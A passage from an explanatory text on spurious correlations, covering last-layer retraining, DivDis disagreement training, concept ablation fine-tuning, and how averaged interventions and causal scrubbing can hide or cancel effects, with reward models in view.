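| Type of bird | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Relation between sentences | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell because the spurious features still help on data like the training set.

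To build the small dataset, a developer has to know which feature is spurious and find cases where it misleads. The earlier layers may also have learned too little about the right feature. The researchers could no longer recover that feature reliably when the correlation was perfect and they replaced the garments with photographs of cars and trucks, which are much harder to recognise than digits. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve the worst group's accuracy but remained susceptible to spurious correlations. Reward models usually end in a similar layer, but all these tests used classifiers.

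### Training models to disagree

A developer who doesn't know which feature is spurious can train several models that fit the data equally well for different reasons. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, present a method called DivDis, which they explain with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier can get every training image right by looking at the animal or by looking at the background. DivDis trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads. Each head must predict the training labels, and the heads' predictions must be unrelated on a set of new, unlabelled images that includes cows on sand and camels on grass. Training minimises

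$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(\hat y_i; \hat y_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is the heads' error on the training data. In the second term, $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when two heads' predictions on the new images are independent. The optional third term stops a head from giving nearly all the new images the same label.

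Rewarding disagreement alone would work less well, because a head could disagree with another on every new image by using the same feature and giving the opposite answer. The mutual information term penalises such a head because its predictions depend completely on the other's. A head that uses the animal and one that uses the background make independent predictions if all four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the new images.

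The developer then labels a few of the new images on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. In the example, one labeled image of a cow on sand is enough to choose between the heads.

Lee and colleagues removed every mismatched image from the bird training data, so that the background predicted the label perfectly. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group, while two separately trained networks reached 34.8%, or 36.0% when the researchers chose between them in the same way. With four labels from the new data, DivDis did better than last-layer retraining with 128. It did worse on the ordinary version of the hair colour task, with 55.0% accuracy on the worst group. A rival method reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned it using information about the groups, but 40.6% without it.

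For a reward model, the unlabelled data would have to include answers that are good and short or bad and long. No method of this kind can separate two features that also coincide in the unlabelled data. Even if longer answers are only usually better there, a head that scores quality and one that scores length will make correlated predictions, and the penalty will push the heads away from those rules.

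### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

If the developer can locate the unwanted feature inside the network but has no data in which it misleads, another option is to block it during training. This is the idea of concept ablation fine-tuning. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction $v$ in a network's activations. At each step of training, the method replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v,$$

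which removes the part of $h$ that lies along $v$. Relying on the concept then cannot lower the training error, so the network has to find another way to fit the data.

In the earlier example, a robot should handle the larger cube, which is always red in training. Let $s$ and $c$ be activations for size and colour, scaled so that they are equal in every training case, and let the correct score be $s$. If both weights start at zero and training adjusts them equally, the network learns $\tfrac12 s + \tfrac12 c$. This score is always zero when somebody swaps the colours, so that $c = -s$. If the developer removes $c$ during training, the network learns a weight of 1 on $s$, and the weight on $c$ stays at zero. The developer can then restore $c$, and the score is still correct after the swap.

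But if the network already relied on colour before fine-tuning, that reliance would return as soon as the developer stopped removing $c$. The method also depends on finding the right direction. If $v$ carries some information about size too, removing it makes the right rule harder to learn.

A network may also represent the same concept in more than one place. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) makes use of this by removing the directions that a model uses to refuse harmful requests, so that training produces a new, independent one. This also makes a concept harder to remove completely. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes deleting the dimension that represents a concept, but predicts that traces of the concept may still be detectable in the remaining dimensions.

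### Averages and cancelling errors

Interventions on a model can also mislead when researchers report only the average effect. Suppose that lengthening an answer raises its score by 3 points on the 40% of prompts that ask for detail and lowers it by 2 points on the rest. The average effect is zero, although length affects the score on every prompt. RATE's estimates are averages too, so a small estimate does not show that a model ignores the attribute.

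*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* gives two real examples in which an average hid differences between cases. In the first, a language model had to complete sentences such as "Bob and Ann went out, and Bob gave a drink to". One sparse autoencoder feature seemed important across the whole dataset, but it was involved only when the repeated name came first. The second example used steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Average behaviour changed smoothly as intended, but a significant fraction of individual answers moved the opposite way. The post recommends reporting the variation between cases alongside the average.

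Cancellation can even make a false hypothesis about a model pass a causal test. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about how a model computes its output. The researcher replaces parts of the input that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, or the activations that depend on them, with values from other cases. If the hypothesis is right, the model's average error should stay the same.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a program that should add up a list of numbers but always gives a total 2 too high. The last number is either −1 or 1, with equal probability. A false hypothesis says that the program ignores this last number. To test it, the researcher replaces the last number with one from another list:

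| Change to the last number | Share of cases | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |

The average error is 2 both before and after, so the false hypothesis passes. An effect exists, but two contributions to the measured quantity cancel, as with the balanced causes that violate faithfulness. Here the researcher can easily solve the problem by checking each case separately, which shows that the error changed in half of them.

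According to the post, such false positives are more likely when a model performs poorly, because there is more room for some errors to shrink while others grow. Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish two hypotheses that predict the same output for every input in the test set, even if they differ on other inputs. This limitation matters for reward models because a policy trained on one may produce answers unlike any the researchers tested.
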